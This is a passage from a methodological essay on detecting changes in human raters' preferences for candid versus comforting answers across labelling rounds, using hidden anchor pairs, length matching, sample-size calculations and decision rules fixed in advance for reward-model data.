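Returning raters may recognise a repeated pair. Someone who remembers choosing the comforting answer may choose it again to be consistent, which would hide a change of mind. Others may realise the pair is a check and read it more carefully. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not detect when their preferences had been swapped, so people may remember their own choices less well than one would expect. But a rater can remember the prompt about the novel without remembering her answer, and that alone may make her more careful.

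Anchors can also become familiar through the instructions. Some projects teach the task with worked comparisons, and if an anchor pair is among them, autumn raters will know the approved answer. The developer should keep the anchors away from the people who write guidelines and training materials.

Finally, words change in meaning or tone. An answer that called a plan "safe" may have meant it was unlikely to fail, but later readers may take it to mean unambitious. If the comforting answers share stock phrases that people have grown tired of, the candid share will rise in all of those pairs. Writing the value-laden pairs in several styles makes it less likely that changes in language will shift them all in the same direction.

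### Placing the anchors in a session

Raters should not be able to tell which pairs are anchors. Putting the repeated block at the start of the session, a design copied from NAEP, keeps new pairs from influencing how raters judge the anchors. But it measures raters only while they are fresh, and their attention may not last.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows how much attention can change within a session. It uses data from people who each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another declined in the second half and partly recovered, yet passed the attention checks. A block of anchors in the first few minutes can miss changes like these. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

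The developer can use short unmarked blocks at the start, middle and end of each session. Each block contains pairs from all three families and begins with two or three old pairs that are left out of the analysis, so that the pair just before each anchor is the same in both rounds. The first block gives the cleanest comparison of values, and the later ones show whether attention declined. The families should appear in mixed order within each block. When Zamaraeva and colleagues labelled uses of "rather than", one annotator marked 5.6 percent of the recent uses as annoying in one batch and 10.0 percent in another batch on a different day. They point out that random ordering makes such drift affect all categories alike, so comparisons between categories suffer less than the overall rate.

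The page should not tell raters when they get an anchor wrong. In the second round of *WarBias* (2026), a project on stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, the application included control cards with planted errors and explained the error at once if a rater missed it. This trains raters well, but raters who have learned from earlier controls will do better on later ones, so the controls no longer measure how carefully they rate the other items.

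The display has to stay the same too. *compar:IA* notes that faster responses may seem more fluent or reliable. If the spring page showed both answers at once and the autumn page makes them appear word by word, the shorter answer will finish first in autumn. The question should not hint at the desired answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, the instructions asked for an overall preference without presenting more personalised answers as desirable, although the study was about personalisation.

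Making the candid and comforting answers equally long is better than correcting for length afterward. The developer then has nothing to subtract, and a corrected rise of 0.69 logits would not depend on any assumption about length. If equal length makes the answers sound unnatural, the candid answer can be longer in five pairs and shorter by as much in the other five. The length pairs are still useful as a warning, because the new labels that train the reward model may contain the same length bias.

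### Replacing pairs in stages

A project that runs many rounds could replace two of the ten pairs in each family each round. Each pair then stays in use for five rounds, and neighbouring rounds share eight pairs per family. The new pairs should match the old ones in subject and length difference. As in exams, new pairs need a trial round first, and errors still build up from one round to the next.

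The developer should retire pairs by age, on a schedule set in advance. Replacing the pairs whose labels changed most would make the trend look stable even if raters had changed their minds about those pairs. An outdated fact is a good reason to remove a pair early, but whoever checks the fact should do so without looking at the labels.

### How many judgments to collect

To detect a rise in the candid share from 60 to 65 percent, the developer needs about 1,470 independent judgments in each round. This gives an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level. The formula is:

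n = (1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.65, and p̄ is their average, 0.625. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Careless choices also raise the number of judgments needed. If 20 percent of choices are random in both rounds, the shares become 58 and 62 percent, and the developer needs about 2,350 judgments. A small set of repeats can miss even a large drift. Zamaraeva and colleagues used 80 hidden repeats per annotator. On these, the annotator whose rate had nearly doubled changed only two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. That difference could easily be chance.

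Judgments from the same person are not independent. If each rater judges ten value-laden pairs and any two of their choices have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgments. That is about 2,800 per round, but they can come from 280 people instead of 1,470.

The formula also doesn't allow for drift in the pairs. If their shifts vary as much as those of the link items in the PISA example (a standard deviation of 0.17 logits), 1,470 independent judgments give only a 63 percent chance of detecting the rise when spread over ten pairs, and a 74 percent chance when spread over thirty.

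Separating a small change in values from a length habit takes many more judgments. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the remaining 0.18 logits in this example, the developer would need about 6,000 independent judgments per family and round, three times as many as it collected. If the candid and comforting answers were equal in length, about 2,800 would be enough, because noise in the length pairs would no longer affect the result.

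### Fixing the decision rules in advance

The table of assumptions gives five estimates between 0.04 and 0.44 logits, and a developer who hopes for a particular result can find a reason to prefer one. Before anyone sees the autumn labels, the developer should therefore write down how to measure length, which correction for carelessness to use, and what to do with pairs that drift away from the rest. The plan should also include thresholds for action. For example, the developer could decide to investigate the labelling if the value-neutral share falls by more than five points, and to discard the round if the estimated share of added random choices exceeds 30 percent.

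For the value-laden pairs, the developer might report a change in values only if the remaining shift is clearly above zero under both the full and the half length effect, and if raters given the old instructions show it too. The invented data fail the first condition, because a shift of 0.18 logits with a margin of 0.22 could be zero. The developer would report that the candid share rose by ten points, that added carelessness probably hid part of the rise, and that longer answers may explain most of it, but not that people have come to value candour more.
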